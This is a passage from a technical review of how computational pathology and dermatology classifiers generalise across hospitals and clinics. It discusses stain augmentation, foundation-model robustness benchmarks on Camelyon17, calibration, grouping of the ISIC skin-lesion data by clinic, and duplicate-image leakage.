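Most teams in the original competition turned the patch scores into a map of the slide and kept the areas above a threshold, rather than treating each flagged patch as a finding. They then used a separate classifier to judge the slide from features such as the number and size of those areas. This can remove scattered false alarms, though it probably helps less when an unfamiliar stain causes errors across a whole slide. It can also remove real tumour. According to Bandi and colleagues, finding more of the isolated tumour cells probably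 means accepting more small false alarms. Of the four best teams, the one that detected these cells most often also raised the most false alarms on tumour-free slides.

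## Stain augmentation and pathology foundation models on Camelyon17

The 2021 baselines lost more than 20 points of accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital, and Koh and colleagues attributed most of the variation between the hospitals to staining. Developers can address this by changing the colours of the training images or by starting from a foundation model already trained on slides from many laboratories. Both methods greatly improve performance at new hospitals, but the features of foundation models still show which hospital an image came from.

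### How software separates the two stains

Most laboratories colour tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the remaining tissue pink. A digital image records only red, green and blue light, so software has to work out how much of each dye produced a pixel's colour. It uses the Beer–Lambert law, which states that each extra layer of dye absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If one layer lets through half of the green light, two layers let through a quarter. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which makes the dyes easy to separate.

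1. The software converts the brightness I of each colour channel into an optical density, using the brightness I₀ of empty glass:

$$OD = -\ln\frac{I}{I_0}$$

2. It splits the three densities of each pixel into contributions from the two dyes:

$$OD = a_H s_H + a_E s_E$$

Here s_H and s_E each hold three numbers that measure how strongly one unit of the dye absorbs red, green and blue light. The software uses standard values for these numbers or estimates them from the slide. It then finds the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin, a_H and a_E, that best fit the pixel.

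3. It changes these amounts. *Stain normalisation* rescales them to match a reference slide, and often replaces the slide's own dye colours with those of the reference. If strongly stained nuclei have a haematoxylin amount of 1.0 on this slide and 1.5 on the reference, every haematoxylin amount goes up by half. *Stain augmentation* changes the amounts at random instead:

$$a' = \alpha a + \beta$$

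Each time a patch comes up in training, the software draws a new α close to 1 and a new β close to 0 for each dye.

4. It adds the two contributions back together and converts the density into brightness.

If a pixel in a nucleus has a green density of 1.0, the tissue there lets through 37% of the green light. Raising both dye amounts by 20% increases the density to 1.2 and reduces the light let through to 30%. The nucleus keeps its shape but looks darker, as it might if another laboratory had stained it.

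Normalisation is meant to make every hospital's slides look alike, so developers have to apply it to each new slide as well as to the training data. They apply augmentation only during training, showing the network the same tissue in many shades so that the exact shade stops being useful for predicting the label.

Tumour tissue often has more densely packed nuclei than normal tissue, so part of the difference in haematoxylin is a real sign of disease. Normalising each patch separately could remove it. Augmentation covers only the range of colours that the developer chose, and a new laboratory's stains may fall outside that range. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, use simulated staining for testing rather than training. They shift images towards selected reference staining conditions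 with measured properties, so they can trace a drop in performance to a particular property of the stain.

### Accuracy with stain augmentation

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) compared colour augmentation with stain normalisation in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, using images from four organs and nine laboratories. They advised developers always to use colour augmentation. Normalisation added little when augmentation was already used, and leaving it out made processing much faster. One task was to find metastases in lymph nodes, on slides from the same collection as Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues cite this result as evidence that stain augmentation can close the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals.

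In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) recommend randomising features that differ between domains but are irrelevant to the label, while preserving those that differ but help to predict it. For Camelyon17, they varied the stain and kept the structure of the tissue. Accuracy at the test hospital reached about 90%, roughly 15 points above the best of the other methods they compared.

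This closes most of the gap to the 93.2% that the 2021 ERM models scored at their training hospitals, with one well-chosen change to the training images. WILDS nevertheless lists such results on a separate leaderboard. Koh and colleagues meant Camelyon17 as a controlled test of general-purpose methods, which have to learn what varies between hospitals from the data of several of them. Stain augmentation builds that knowledge into the training. This is sensible in a pathology department, but it is little evidence of whether the same method would help with satellite images, where nobody has a similar formula for the difference between two continents.

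### PRISM: eight foundation models and 20 hospital pairs

Developers who use foundation models don't need to supply such a formula. Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with older image networks, under eleven kinds of realistic image change and on deliberately dissimilar test data. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalised better, though the gains shrank as the models got larger.

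Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, ran the most detailed test of pathology foundation models on Camelyon17. Of the eight models tested, CLIP was trained on general images and captions from the web, PLIP and CONCH on pathology images with text, and the other five (UNI, Virchow2, GigaPath, H-Optimus-0 and Midnight) on pathology slides alone. Koyun froze each model and fitted a *linear probe* to its features, in this case a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of tumour.

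Koyun trained each probe on patches from a single hospital and tested it at each of the other four, giving 20 source-target pairs across the five hospitals. Koyun repeated this with six training set sizes, from 140 to 14,000 labelled patches, and three random seeds, for a total of 2,880 transfer tests.

With all the labels, the mean AUROC at the new hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2. Given a tumour patch and a normal patch, CLIP therefore rates the normal patch as more likely to be tumour about one time in nine, and Virchow2 about one time in 250. The AUROCs in the table are instead averaged over all six amounts of training data.

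| Model | Pretraining data | Mean transfer AUROC | Pairs where more labels worsened calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | General web images with text | 0.849 | 8 of 20 |
| PLIP | Pathology images from Twitter | 0.966 | 1 of 20 |
| CONCH | Curated pathology images with text | 0.984 | 0 of 20 |
| Midnight | 92,000 slides | 0.989 | 0 of 20 |
| GigaPath | 171,000 slides | 0.992 | 1 of 20 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 500,000 slides | 0.992 | 0 of 20 |
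| UNI | 100,000 slides | 0.994 | 0 of 20 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 0.995 | 0 of 20 |

Extra labels barely improved Virchow2's score. The model's average score across all six label amounts is only 0.001 below its score with the full 14,000. UNI scored almost as high, although it was pretrained on about a thirtieth as many slides.

To measure calibration, Koyun used the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts the N predictions into bins by their predicted probability of tumour, and averages the gap in each bin between that probability and the observed share of tumour patches:

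$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{observed}(B_m) - \text{predicted}(B_m)\big|$$

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and Koyun used 15 bins. More labels from the source hospital lowered the ECE at the target hospital in 150 of the 160 combinations of model and hospital pair. The mean change was −0.149, which is large given that a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

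Part of this gain probably comes from the probe. The logistic regression penalises large weights, and with few labels this penalty keeps all the probabilities close to 50%. A probe that gave every tumour patch 60% and every normal patch 40% would rank them perfectly and still have an ECE of 0.4. As labels accumulate, the penalty has less effect and the probe becomes more confident. On the six other datasets in the study, Koyun found that the probes were underconfident in 252 of 288 cases.

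Extra confidence helps a probe only if it is usually right. Koyun also moved probes between datasets with different labels, for instance from tumour in lymph nodes to types of colon polyp. The probes did little better than chance on the new task, and training them on more source labels raised the ECE in 28 of 32 combinations. Across both kinds of transfer, the ECE rose in 86–88% of combinations with an AUROC below 0.85, and in 1–8% of those above it. Within Camelyon17, only CLIP had any pairs below 0.85, so the threshold there depends on one model.

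Calibration depended more on the target hospital than on the source. Mean ECE had a standard deviation of 0.043 between target hospitals and 0.020 between source hospitals, whereas for AUROC both figures were 0.008. *Temperature scaling*, a well-known remedy for bad calibration, divides the log-odds of every prediction by one constant. When Koyun fitted that constant on patches from the source hospital, the scaling made ECE at the target hospital worse in 16% of cases.

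These results are not directly comparable with the official Camelyon17 scores. Koyun drew 20,000 patches per hospital, half of them tumour, trained on one hospital instead of three, and reported AUROC instead of accuracy. The training and test patches within a hospital also come from the same slides. If they had been split by slide, the share of tumour patches would have ranged from 0.1% to 83% across the parts of the data, because most of a hospital's tumour patches come from two or three of its roughly ten slides. The transfer tests avoid this overlap, but they also use few slides, so the gap of 0.001 between UNI and Virchow2 is meaningless.

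Koyun also kept the features frozen and used a single penalty setting. On three of the other datasets, changing the penalty barely affected the ranking of models by AUROC but greatly changed their ranking by ECE on data from the source. The finding that foundation models rank patches well at new hospitals is therefore better supported than any claim about which of them is best calibrated.

### Traces of the hospital in the features

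A patch's features place it in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers can check whether its nearest neighbours in that space show the same tissue or come from the same hospital.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, did this for ten models. They took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection of tumour data, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Their *robustness index* counts, over the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, how many share its cancer type, and divides this by how many share its centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

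A logistic regression on the same features identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for every foundation model, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common centre. It identified the cancer type with only 69% to 83% accuracy. The centre also affected the errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier based on Phikon-v2 predicted the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that type came from the same centre as the test patch more than 95% of the time. If the centre had no influence, the figure would be 20%.

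Kömen and colleagues then built PathoROB, a public benchmark of robustness to medical centres. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it combines slides from Camelyon, The Cancer Genome Atlas and a collection of oesophageal cancers, with 28 tissue classes and 34 centres in all. It also changes the index, counting only the neighbours that match a patch in one respect and differ in the other:

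$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{same tissue, other hospital}}{\text{same tissue, other hospital} + \text{other tissue, same hospital}}$$

Suppose a tumour patch from Hospital A has eleven neighbours: eight tumour patches from A, two tumour patches from B and one normal patch from A. The older index is 10/9, or about 1.1, because ten neighbours share the patch's tissue type and nine share its hospital. The eight that share both pull the ratio towards 1. PathoROB's index excludes them and is 2/3, because two of the remaining three neighbours share the patch's tissue type. This index is 1 when all the remaining neighbours match only in tissue type, and 0 when they all match only in hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

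Some models do much worse on Camelyon than their averages over three collections suggest. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 Camelyon patches, and the index ranged from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 93% to 99%, and identified the hospital with 91% to 100%. Nearly all the models therefore encode both tissue type and hospital, but they differ in which has more influence on a patch's position in the embedding space.

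The index has a weakness on this dataset. Most close neighbours share both the tissue and the hospital, so fewer than half of the patches contribute to any model's score. For UNI fewer than one in ten do. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that covers every patch:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Here d_SO is the mean distance from a patch to the five nearest patches with the same tissue from other hospitals, and d_OS is the mean distance to the five nearest patches with different tissue from the same hospital. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to the same tissue from other hospitals. The median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models, but the lowest tenth of margins averaged below zero for every model.

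Five of these models also appear in Koyun's tests, so one can set the two sets of results side by side.

| Model | Mean transfer AUROC | Hospital recognised | Robustness index | Patches with zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.995 | 95.7% | 0.806 | 12.9% |
| UNI | 0.994 | 99.9% | 0.108 | 65.1% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.992 | 96.5% | 0.659 | 31.5% |
| GigaPath | 0.992 | 99.0% | 0.375 | 47.0% |
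| CONCH | 0.984 | 95.4% | 0.662 | 22.5% |

UNI ranks tumour patches at new hospitals as well as Virchow2 does, yet the hospital can be predicted almost perfectly from its features, and most patches lie closer to different tissue from the same hospital than to the same tissue from another. CONCH has a much better index than UNI but a slightly lower AUROC. At least in these five models, how strongly the features encode the hospital does not predict how well a probe trained at one hospital ranks patches at another.

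### The same slides on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the scanner from that of staining and patients. They scanned each of 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five devices, two of them the same model. They then compared 14 networks, 13 for pathology and one trained on everyday photographs.

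One test took a slide scanned on one device and searched another device's scans for the most similar slide. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the best match was the same physical slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5, a successor to CONCH, but only 25.8% of the time with Phikon-v2. Between the two devices of the same scanner model, every network matched nearly all the slides correctly, which confirms that the failures came from differences between scanner models.

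Thiringer and colleagues also trained classifiers on The Cancer Genome Atlas to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers, and applied them to all five sets of scans. The AUROC was broadly similar across scanners, with some drops for tumour grade. The predicted classes were less stable. Agreement between scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For most pairs of scanners, the predicted probabilities also shifted systematically up or down, so a patient could fall above a fixed threshold on one scanner and below it on another.

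The studies disagree about which models are robust. Virchow2 was the best of ten in de Jong and colleagues' study and had one of the highest indices on Camelyon, but it was among the worst at keeping the same neighbours across scanners. The tests measure different properties, and a model can preserve the coarse distinction between tumour and normal tissue while losing the finer resemblances between breast cancers. Kömen and colleagues found that models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), whereas Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation with data, size or age. A developer who expects a change of scanner should therefore test for that change rather than rely on a general ranking.

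### How both findings can be true

Koyun trained each probe on patches from a single hospital. All of those patches carried that hospital's trace, so the trace could not help the probe tell tumour from normal tissue during training.

The trace can still matter when the probe moves. A linear probe computes the log-odds of tumour from the features z as

$$s(z) = w \cdot z + b.$$

Suppose a new hospital's stain and scanner shift the features of every patch by the same amount δ. Every score then changes by w · δ, so the order of the patches and the AUROC stay the same, but the probabilities change. If the shift adds 2 to the log-odds, a patch that would have scored 20% scores 65%. Real shifts are less uniform, but this simple case fits the results on the five scanners, where ranking held up but calibration did not. It would also explain why the target hospital affected calibration so much in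 Koyun's tests.

Such a shift has serious consequences where tumour is rare. The figures below assume that the scores of tumour and normal patches follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags one normal patch in 1,000 finds about 75% of tumour patches at an AUROC of 0.996, but only 2% at 0.766, the AUROC of Siddique and colleagues' ResNet-18 at the test hospital. The foundation models are therefore much better. But if every score at a new hospital is one standard deviation higher, the AUROC remains 0.996 while the same threshold flags 18 normal patches in 1,000. Where 1% of patches show tumour, the share of flagged patches that show tumour then falls from 88% to 34%.

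The trace does more harm when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, as in the invented example of two hospitals. Grisi and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on data in which they gradually raised the correlation between hospital and label from none to complete. Models with a higher median margin kept more of their performance. On Camelyon, the rank correlation between the margin and the performance kept was 0.88 at the hospitals used in training and 0.64 at unseen hospitals, where ordinary difficulties of transfer also affect performance.

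They ran a similar test with four models that summarise whole slides, on prostate biopsies from two centres. Over the full range of correlations, the models lost 6.5% to 24.5% of their above-chance performance on biopsies from centres in the training data.

Koyun's samples cannot reveal this failure, because they are balanced within each hospital, like the official Camelyon17 data.

### Attempts to remove the trace

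Stain normalisation does not solve the problem for foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues combined it with a statistical correction of the features and still saw performance drop between medical centres. de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's trace from the features afterwards without bias. Because patients differ between hospitals, the directions in feature space that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease, so removing the hospital directions would also damage the disease information.

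Further training of the foundation model has done better. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the mean PathoROB index rose for every model, by between 0.048 and 0.366, with the largest gains on Camelyon. Most models ended up near 0.9, and their features separated tissue classes about as well as before. This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection by de Jong and colleagues, although at an index of 0.9 some neighbourhoods still reflect the hospital more than the tissue. Kleppe (2026) describes a remedy that leaves the foundation model unchanged and adds terms to the training loss of the classifier built on it to make that classifier more robust.

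Adding a few slides with varied staining or from the target site to the training data can also improve performance considerably. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, and the models performed best under these changes when the training data included a small number of slides with varied staining. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), even a small share of training data from the target site quickly improved performance there. This matches the mixed-to-test result on Camelyon17, where a single slide from the test hospital closed about half the gap for a network trained from scratch.

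### Possible overlap between pretraining data and Camelyon

The Camelyon slides have been public for years, so a foundation model may have trained on slides from the "unseen" test hospital. Pretraining uses no tumour labels, so the model would not have learned which tissue is tumour. It could still have learned how tissue looks with that hospital's stain and scanner, which are what make the hospital new to a classifier.

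Grisi and colleagues checked developers' disclosures for the 20 models in their study and found Camelyon listed in the pretraining data of only one, GPFM. Some developers describe their data only in part, so other models' pretraining data could also include Camelyon slides. This is hard to rule out for Virchow2 and H-Optimus-0, because Koyun gives the number of pretraining slides but doesn't name any collection.

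The limited evidence on the effect of overlap is mixed. GPFM has one of the worst robustness indices on Camelyon, 0.034, and the hospital can be predicted from its features with 99.9% balanced accuracy, so pretraining on the slides did not remove information about their origin. Midnight-12k, a version of Midnight trained only on The Cancer Genome Atlas, had the best median margin on patches from that collection but only the seventh best on Camelyon. Phikon was also trained on the Atlas and did poorly on both. None of these comparisons measures transfer AUROC with and without the overlap, which would require pretraining the same model twice, with the Camelyon slides as the only difference in the data.

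## ISIC skin images grouped by the clinic they came from

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion images, which *CAMEO* (2026) describes as a pool of contributions from many centres. Most of the images come from dermatoscopes. ISIC also runs yearly challenges in automatically recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and other lesions. Unlike Camelyon17, the archive has no official split for testing a model at a new clinic. The challenges have their own training and test images, but researchers studying a change of clinic have to define the domains themselves.

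Most studies that group ISIC images by clinic start from three collections. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 images of common pigmented lesions from Austria and Australia, released through the ISIC archive. BCN20000 has 19,424 images taken at the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona between 2010 and 2016. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *BCN20000*, deliberately included hard cases, such as lesions on nails and mucous membranes, lesions too large for the dermatoscope's opening, and lesions with little pigment. MSK comes from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Testing a model on BCN20000 after training it on HAM10000 therefore changes the cameras and the patients, and also makes the selection of lesions harder.

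The 25,331 training images in the 2019 ISIC challenge combine all of HAM10000 with about 12,400 images from Barcelona and about 2,900 from New York.

### Three ways to define the domains

| | Seven datasets | Fed-ISIC2019 | Clinic, age and body site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | HAM10000, MSK, SONIC, UDA, PH2, Derm7pt, Dermofit | Barcelona, New York, Australia, and three imaging machines in Vienna | Eleven subsets of HAM10000, BCN20000 and MSK |
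| Images | 26,756 | 23,247 | 15,044 |
| Smallest and largest domain | 200 and 10,015 | 439 and 12,413 | 218 and 4,699 |
| Task | Seven lesion types | Eight lesion types | Melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole) |
| Usual score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC and AUPRC |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization*, use the seven-dataset protocol from an earlier paper by Yoon and colleagues. They hold out one dataset, train on the other six, and repeat this for every dataset except HAM10000, which always stays in training. Only some of the seven belong to the ISIC archive, and the datasets differ in more than the clinic they came from. Dermofit consists of close-ups from an ordinary camera, while Derm7pt mixes such photographs with dermatoscope images. SONIC comes from a study of moles in children,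 and almost all of its images show benign nevi.

Fed-ISIC2019 is part of *FLamby* (2022), a benchmark for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging its parameters instead of their images. It divides most of the 2019 challenge's training images among six "clients", which papers often call six centres. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) explains that the six clients come from only four clinics, because the Austrian clinic is split into three clients, one for each imaging machine. The three Austrian clients and the Australian one make up HAM10000. The standard split puts images from all six clients in both the training and test sets, so it measures performance at clinics the model has trained on, unless a study holds a clinic out of training.

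Fed-ISIC2019 uses balanced accuracy as its score. The most common class makes up 49% of the images and the rarest less than 1%. A program that gave every image the most common label would have an accuracy of 49% but a balanced accuracy of 12.5%, because it would get one class entirely right and seven entirely wrong.

Fogelberg and colleagues defined the third grouping in 2023. It divides each collection by the patient's age (30 or under, or over 30) and by the lesion's location on the body, so a researcher can change the clinic while keeping the age group and body site fixed, or change the age group or site within one collection. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues, 2023) used this grouping to test domain adaptation.

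*BenchMD* (2023) trains on BCN20000 and tests on HAM10000 and on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs from Brazil. It merges the diagnoses into five broad categories so that the datasets can be compared, but the categories don't always include the same diagnoses. For example, "other diseases" includes benign keratosis in HAM10000 but not in BCN20000, so some apparent errors on HAM10000 may come from this difference in labels.

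### Seven datasets: the target matters more than the method

Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on everyday photographs to compare ordinary training on all the source datasets with four specialised methods. One of the four was their own, which limits how many independent directions the features can vary in. *Domain Generalization with Small Data* (Chen, Gal and colleagues, 2024) later extended the comparison to ten methods. The table gives accuracies.

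| Held-out dataset | Images | Ordinary training | Li and colleagues' method | Best of ten methods in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermofit | 1,212 | 0.249 | 0.279 | 0.383 |
| Derm7pt | 1,926 | 0.568 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| UDA | 601 | 0.626 | 0.698 | 0.749 |
| MSK | 3,551 | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.728 |
| PH2 | 200 | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.942 |
| SONIC | 9,251 | 0.861 | 0.927 | 0.989 |

With ordinary training, accuracy differs by 61 points between Dermofit and SONIC. On any single target, accuracy differs by at most 7 points among the five methods in the 2020 paper, and by at most 16 points among the ten in the later paper.

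Much of the spread in accuracy between targets probably has little to do with clinics. Almost every lesion in SONIC is a nevus, so a high score there mainly shows that the model readily predicts that class. Dermofit's images come from an ordinary camera instead of a dermatoscope, and training on more dermatoscope images may not help with them. A network trained on HAM10000 alone scored 0.300 on Dermofit, slightly above the 0.249 of one trained on all six other datasets. Across the six targets, however, the extra training datasets raised average accuracy from 0.409 to 0.629.

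The protocol also lacks a mixed-to-test control and a score for the same model on new images from its training datasets, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy on a dataset such as Derm7pt is due to the shift.

PH2 is too small to show which method is better. Its test portion has 60 images (30% of 200), so each image changes the score by 1.7 points, and the 2020 method leads ordinary training by one image. A score of 0.80 on 60 images has a standard error of about 5 points.

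The best method's average accuracy rose from 0.670 in 2020 to 0.733 in 2024, compared with 0.629 for ordinary training. Much of the gain over ordinary training comes from SWAD, a general-purpose technique that averages a network's weights over many steps of training. Chen and colleagues built the 2024 method on SWAD, but ordinary training with SWAD already reached 0.702. Their own additions therefore contributed about 3 of the 10 points by which they beat ordinary training alone. Their scores for ordinary training are identical to those in the 2020 paper.

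### Fed-ISIC2019: four clinics counted as six

*FedDAG* (2025) tested models on new sites by holding out one Fed-ISIC2019 client at a time, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs. With the standard federated method, which averages the clients' models, the AUROC was about 0.71 to 0.74 on the Barcelona, New York and Australian clients and 0.91 to 0.96 on the three Viennese ones.

When a Viennese client is held out, the other two remain in training, so the model has seen patients from the same hospital, photographed on different machines. It has seen nothing from Barcelona when Barcelona is held out. The scores of 0.71 to 0.74 are therefore the better guide to a new clinic, and an average over all six clients would look much more reassuring. The Viennese images may also be easier to classify. Training on the other three clinics and holding out all of Vienna at once would test this.

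### Changing the clinic, the age group or the body site

Chamarthi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell melanomas from nevi on 4,699 HAM10000 images, all showing lesions on the body in patients over 30. They tested it on ten other sets of images, with and without domain adaptation. The table compares the unadapted network with ADDA, one of the eight adaptation methods they tried.

| Target set | Images | Melanomas | Chance AUPRC | AUROC, unadapted | AUROC, ADDA | AUPRC, unadapted | AUPRC, ADDA |
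|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM, 30 or under | 557 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| HAM, head and neck | 220 | 99 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| HAM, palms and soles | 218 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Barcelona | 4,639 | 1,918 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Barcelona, 30 or under | 879 | 71 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Barcelona, head and neck | 932 | 612 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
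| Barcelona, palms and soles | 297 | 192 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| New York | 1,847 | 565 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| New York, 30 or under | 464 | 37 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| New York, head and neck | 292 | 175 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The most striking result came from New York, where the unadapted network had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing, on images with the same age group and body site as in training. At Barcelona it reached 0.65. Its AUROC averaged 0.74 over the three sets from HAM10000 and 0.59 over the seven from other clinics, so changing the collection lowered performance more than changing the age group or body site within it. The tables don't include a score on new images from the source set, so the full size of the drop is unknown.

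The adaptation methods use unlabelled images in different ways. ADDA trains a second network to classify whether an image's features came from the source or the target, and adjusts the target features until that network can no longer separate the two. Others directly match the statistics of the source and target features, much as CORAL does. Over the ten sets, the mean AUROC rose from 0.635 without adaptation to between 0.707 and 0.727 for seven of the methods. The eighth, DAN, reached only 0.652.

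This is a large gain for a clinic that can supply only unlabelled images. It is somewhat surprising because melanoma is far more common in some target sets than in the source, so Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to feature matching should apply. Yet the Barcelona head-and-neck set, which has the highest share of melanoma, had one of the largest gains. Adaptation did not raise performance to a useful level everywhere. No method exceeded 0.64 on the main New York set, and none beat the unadapted network on New York patients aged 30 or under.

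Chamarthi and colleagues kept the best of 20 training epochs in each run. If they chose that epoch by its score on labelled target images, these figures are too optimistic for a clinic without labels. The figures are also imprecise for sets with very few melanomas. The palms and soles set in HAM10000, for example, has 15 melanomas and 203 nevi, so an AUROC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.07 from the sampling of patients alone.

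### Why AUPRC scores from different clinics cannot be compared

The AUPRC summarises *precision*, the share of alarms that are true, over all levels of *recall*, another name for sensitivity. With π for the share of melanomas in the test set, t for the recall and f for the share of nevi that the model wrongly flags, the earlier formula for true alarms becomes

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

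A model that guesses at random flags the same fraction of melanomas as of nevi (t = f), so its precision at every threshold equals π, the share of melanomas in the set. The chance level of the AUPRC is therefore also π, which is 0.10 for the HAM10000 source set, 0.41 for the matching Barcelona set and 0.66 for Barcelona's head-and-neck set.

The share of melanomas also changes the scores of models that do better than chance. Take an invented model that wrongly flags a share t² of the nevi whenever it finds a share t of the melanomas. To find half of the melanomas, it has to flag a quarter of the nevi. Its AUROC is 2/3 at any clinic, whatever the share of melanomas. Putting f = t² into the formula for precision and averaging over all levels of recall gives

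$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1 - \pi)t}\, dt = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \ln\frac{1}{\pi}.$$

| Share of melanomas | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 41% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 66% | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The model is equally good at separating melanomas from nevi in all three rows, but its AUPRC more than triples.

In the real results, the unadapted network's AUPRC rises from 0.57 on the main Barcelona set to 0.73 on the head-and-neck set, while its AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.61. Someone who read only the AUPRC would conclude that the network does better on head-and-neck lesions, when it ranks them less accurately.

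Subtracting the chance level does not solve the problem, because the invented model's AUPRC still exceeds chance by different amounts in the three rows (0.16, 0.21 and 0.15). Chamarthi and colleagues report the percentage change from the unadapted network, which they say allows equal comparison across datasets. However, the same absolute gain is a larger percentage on sets where the unadapted network scored low. On Barcelona patients aged 30 or under, ADDA raised the AUPRC by 89%, from 0.19 to 0.36. On Barcelona's palms and soles, where the network started at 0.77, even a perfect model could have gained only 30%. The AUROC gains on these two sets were 0.10 and 0.08.

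Researchers who want to compare precision between clinics can measure t and f at each clinic and use the same π in the formula for all of them. The AUPRC is still useful for comparing methods on a single test set, because the share of melanomas is the same for every method.

### Duplicate images

The ISIC archive often has several images of the same lesion, and Chamarthi and colleagues warn that duplicates are not always marked. HAM10000 has lesion identifiers, which show that its 10,015 images cover roughly 7,500 lesions. Splitting the images at random puts some lesions in both the training and test sets, so a network can recognise a lesion it has already seen instead of diagnosing it.

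Ma, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Refer*, found 2,302 lesion identifiers in both the training and the test part of Fed-ISIC2019. Each of them accounts for at least one test image, so at least 2,302 of the 4,650 test images, or 49.5%, show a lesion that was also in the training data. Suppose a model is right on 95% of repeated lesions and 75% of new ones. If half the test images show repeated lesions, its measured accuracy is

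$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.85,$$

ten points higher than it would be for new patients.

Duplicates can make the effect of a new clinic look larger or smaller than it is. Repeated lesions exaggerate the drop in score if they raise the score at the training clinics but not at the new one. The drop can also be hidden if the supposedly new data contain images from the training set. This can easily happen with ISIC because the releases overlap. HAM10000 was the training set for lesion classification in the 2018 challenge and was also included in the 2019 set, so a model trained on HAM10000 and tested on "ISIC 2019" may be tested partly on its own training images.

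*A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (Schmitz, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of skin-cancer classifiers and related programs. HAM10000 was the most common dataset, and most studies held out part of the data for testing. Three studies used both HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, and one of those also used BCN20000. Because these datasets overlap, good results on several of them are not independent confirmations, and they are even weaker evidence that a model works at a new clinic. Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless treat HAM10000 and ISIC 2018 as two datasets for checking whether a network performs consistently.

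Some researchers remove the overlap. Chamarthi and colleagues removed repeated lesions from their HAM10000 source set. *CAMEO* kept all images of a lesion in the same part of the data and excluded every HAM10000 image from its external ISIC test. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024), which describes the dermatology foundation model PanDerm, used a cleaned version of BCN20000 because of leakage.

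### The 2019 challenge: lesions of an unknown type

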